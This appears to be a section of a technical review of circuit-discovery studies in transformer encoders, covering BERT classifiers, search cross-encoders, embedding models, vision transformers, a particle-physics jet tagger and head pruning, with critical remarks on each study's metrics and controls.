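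One of the earliest studies of circuits in BERT-like encoders used contextual decomposition, which the CircuitKIT comparison calls CD-T. In *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024) tested the method on BERT-base, which they had fine-tuned on 2,907 pathology reports to predict prostate cancer grade with 85.8% accuracy. Later work applied the method to GPT-2 small. It splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average, then tracks how much of the deviation reaches a later component. Starting from the class scores, Hsu and colleagues picked the six most influential heads, then the six with the most influence on those, and so on back through the network.

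Their units were heads at particular token positions, of which a long report has about 70,000. A circuit of 30 such units recovered 46.0% of the full model's raw score for the right class, compared with 41.9% for 18 units found by path patching and about 1% for random choices of either size. Both methods did far better than random selection, but because the circuits differ in size, the comparison does not show which method is better. The raw score can also change without changing which class the model predicts. Because Hsu and colleagues kept the attention weights fixed when tracking deviations, their method can miss heads that work by changing where later heads attend, as S-Inhibition Heads do.

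Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, looked for circuits in BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned to recognise biased news sentences. They created the contrasting input by replacing the words experts had marked as biased with the [MASK] token. They then restored each head's original output in turn, ranked the heads by how much this changed the prediction, and tested circuits of 1 to 30 heads. They describe this method as an adaptation of ACDC, but it scores heads individually and does not test edges.

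In the BERT models, larger circuits recovered steadily more of the gap in predicted bias between biased and unbiased sentences. In RoBERTa-base with ordinary fine-tuning, they recovered almost none of it, and RoBERTa-large was hard to reduce even to 30 heads. Model size may explain part of the difference, since 30 heads are 21% of the heads in a base model but only 8% of those in a large one. Size cannot explain the result for RoBERTa-base, which has as many heads as BERT-base.

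The predictions came from a new linear classifier trained on each model's final vectors, so the circuits may not be the ones the model's own classifier relies on. The placeholder also removes the biased word without supplying a neutral one, and it was absent from fine-tuning. Replacing "slammed" with "criticised", for example, would isolate the bias more cleanly.

### Search and embedding models

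The most detailed account of a BERT-like encoder comes from work on search. A cross-encoder takes a query and a document together and outputs a single relevance score, which can serve directly as the metric. *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) traces how a 12-layer cross-encoder based on a small version of BERT computes this score. BM25 is a classic formula that ranks documents by how often they contain the query's words. It gives more weight to rare words, adds less credit for each repetition of a word, and penalizes long documents.

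For contrasts, the researchers appended either a query word to a document, such as "Quebec", or a related word, such as "Toronto". They then used path patching to work backwards from the score and found three groups of heads:

- Thirteen Matching Heads, in the early and middle layers, attend from query words to identical or similar words in the document.
- Two heads in layers 8 and 9 spread information about the rarer query words to the rest of the query.
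- Four Relevance Scoring Heads in layer 10 collect the results at the marker whose final vector gives the score.

Replacing the Matching Heads' outputs with their averages lowered the mean score of documents with an added query word from 5.15 to −4.39. Lu and colleagues also found that one direction in the token embeddings tracks how rare a word is. When they changed a word's value along this direction, the scores of documents containing that word mostly moved as predicted.

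Finally, they fitted a linear formula to the Matching Heads' attention and the rarity values. On held-out examples, its predictions correlated at 0.82 with the model's scores, compared with 0.42 for BM25. This shows that the identified parts carry much of the relevant information, but it does not prove that the model combines them in the same way as the formula. The study also leaves out the MLPs. It still comes close to the standard set by the indirect-object circuit, because it specifies components, their functions and the connections between them, and uses interventions for several of the steps.

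An embedding model outputs a vector, so it needs another vector to compare with. Parry, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MechIR*, a software library for studying search models, use the similarity between a document's vector and a query's vector, such as their dot product. To get something closer to a logit difference, we can use two fixed reference vectors, a and b:

m = e · a − e · b

Here e is the vector of the text under study, a could come from a text that should match it, and b from one that should not. A head that increases e's similarity to a and b equally has no effect on m. The metric also misses any other change to e that doesn't affect the choice between a and b, so a circuit found this way explains only this comparison, not the whole embedding.

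Parry and colleagues added query words to documents and patched the heads of two models. Several heads responded consistently in the cross-encoder, but none stood out in the model that embeds queries and documents separately. A small circuit may therefore be harder to find in an embedding model, though this was only a demonstration on 1,000 examples.

### Edges in a vision encoder

Edge searches do work in image encoders. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapted ACDC to two vision transformers, which treat image patches as tokens and let every patch attend to every other. One was ViT-B, an image classifier with 12 layers of 12 heads. The other was OpenCLIP, which embeds images and texts in the same space, so they used the dot product of the image and class-name embeddings as the class score. They made each contrasting image by cutting out the object and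 filling the gap with plausible background.

They gave all the heads in a layer a single shared input to reduce the number of edges. This leaves 2,041 edges in ViT-B instead of 32,491, not counting those inside heads. But the graph cannot show which head uses a signal, or whether the signal affects that head's query, key or value.

In ViT-B, the circuits recognised their class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the edges, about a tenth as many as EAP-IG needed for similar accuracy. But the test used only images of each circuit's own class, so a circuit that always predicted that class would also have scored 100%. Repeated searches for the same class found circuits that shared 60 to 80% of their combined edges.

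Żukowska and colleagues also looked for the circuit behind typographic attacks, in which misleading text on an image changes OpenCLIP's answer. Suppressing the attack's typical signal in that circuit cut the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Circuits of random edges did not have this effect. The intervention changed the outputs of whole components, though, so it does not confirm the individual edges.

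These results suggest that bidirectional attention is not a major obstacle to an edge search. They don't resolve the problem of BERT's normalisation, because the method assumes the residual stream is a plain sum.

### Zero ablation in a jet classifier

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Rai and Ganguly trained a small transformer encoder to distinguish sprays of particles (jets) produced by top quarks from those produced by lighter particles. They trained it with five random seeds and ranked its 16 main heads by zero ablation, as Michel and colleagues had done in BERT. The same six heads ranked highest for every seed.

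That agreement is surprising because nothing distinguishes one head in a layer from another before training, so independent random starts should give the important roles to heads with different numbers. The runs may have shared their starting weights, which could explain the agreement. But Prasanna and colleagues started each of their runs from the same pre-trained BERT, and their lists of surviving heads still agreed only weakly.

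With the other ten heads set to zero, the six-head circuit had an area under the ROC curve of 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full model and 0.5 for guessing. Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and 8 of the 200 sets did at least as well as the chosen one. The ranking therefore helps, but many other small sets also work.

Rai and Ganguly then used path patching on one of the five models to give each head a role. They measured how much of the gap between the contrasting and the original run each head restored:

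(patched score − contrasting score) / (original score − contrasting score)

This measure is unreliable when the gap is small. Here the contrast barely changed the average score, and in the wrong direction, from 0.021 on the original jets to 0.089 on the contrasting ones. The head labelled the primary source had a value of 4.25, so patching it moved the score to 0.089 − 4.25 × 0.068 = −0.20. This score is on the background class's side and further from the contrasting score than the original score was. The average was probably so close to zero because it mixed the two kinds of jet, whose scores have opposite signs. An MNLI experiment could avoid this by testing each label separately and first checking that the contrast changes the model's answer.

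### Head scores in current use

Researchers still use the head importance score for its original purpose, making models smaller. *Pruning for Performance* (Do, Saran and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a multilingual BERT trained with a BiLSTM to recognise idioms and metaphors in Konkani, a language of India's west coast. The team removed the 12 of 144 heads that scored zero. Accuracy on idioms rose from 82% to 83%, while accuracy on metaphors fell from 88% to 78%. The metaphor test had only about 40 sentences, so the drop represents roughly four sentences.

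A head's average absolute gradient is exactly zero only if its gradient is zero on every example, which is unusual for a head that contributes to the prediction. The code may not have computed gradients for those 12 heads, in which case their scores would not measure their importance. Pruning them also removed only about 1.3% of the model's parameters, because most of the parameters are in its large multilingual vocabulary and its MLPs. Do and colleagues report 8.33% of the parameters, but that is the share of heads.
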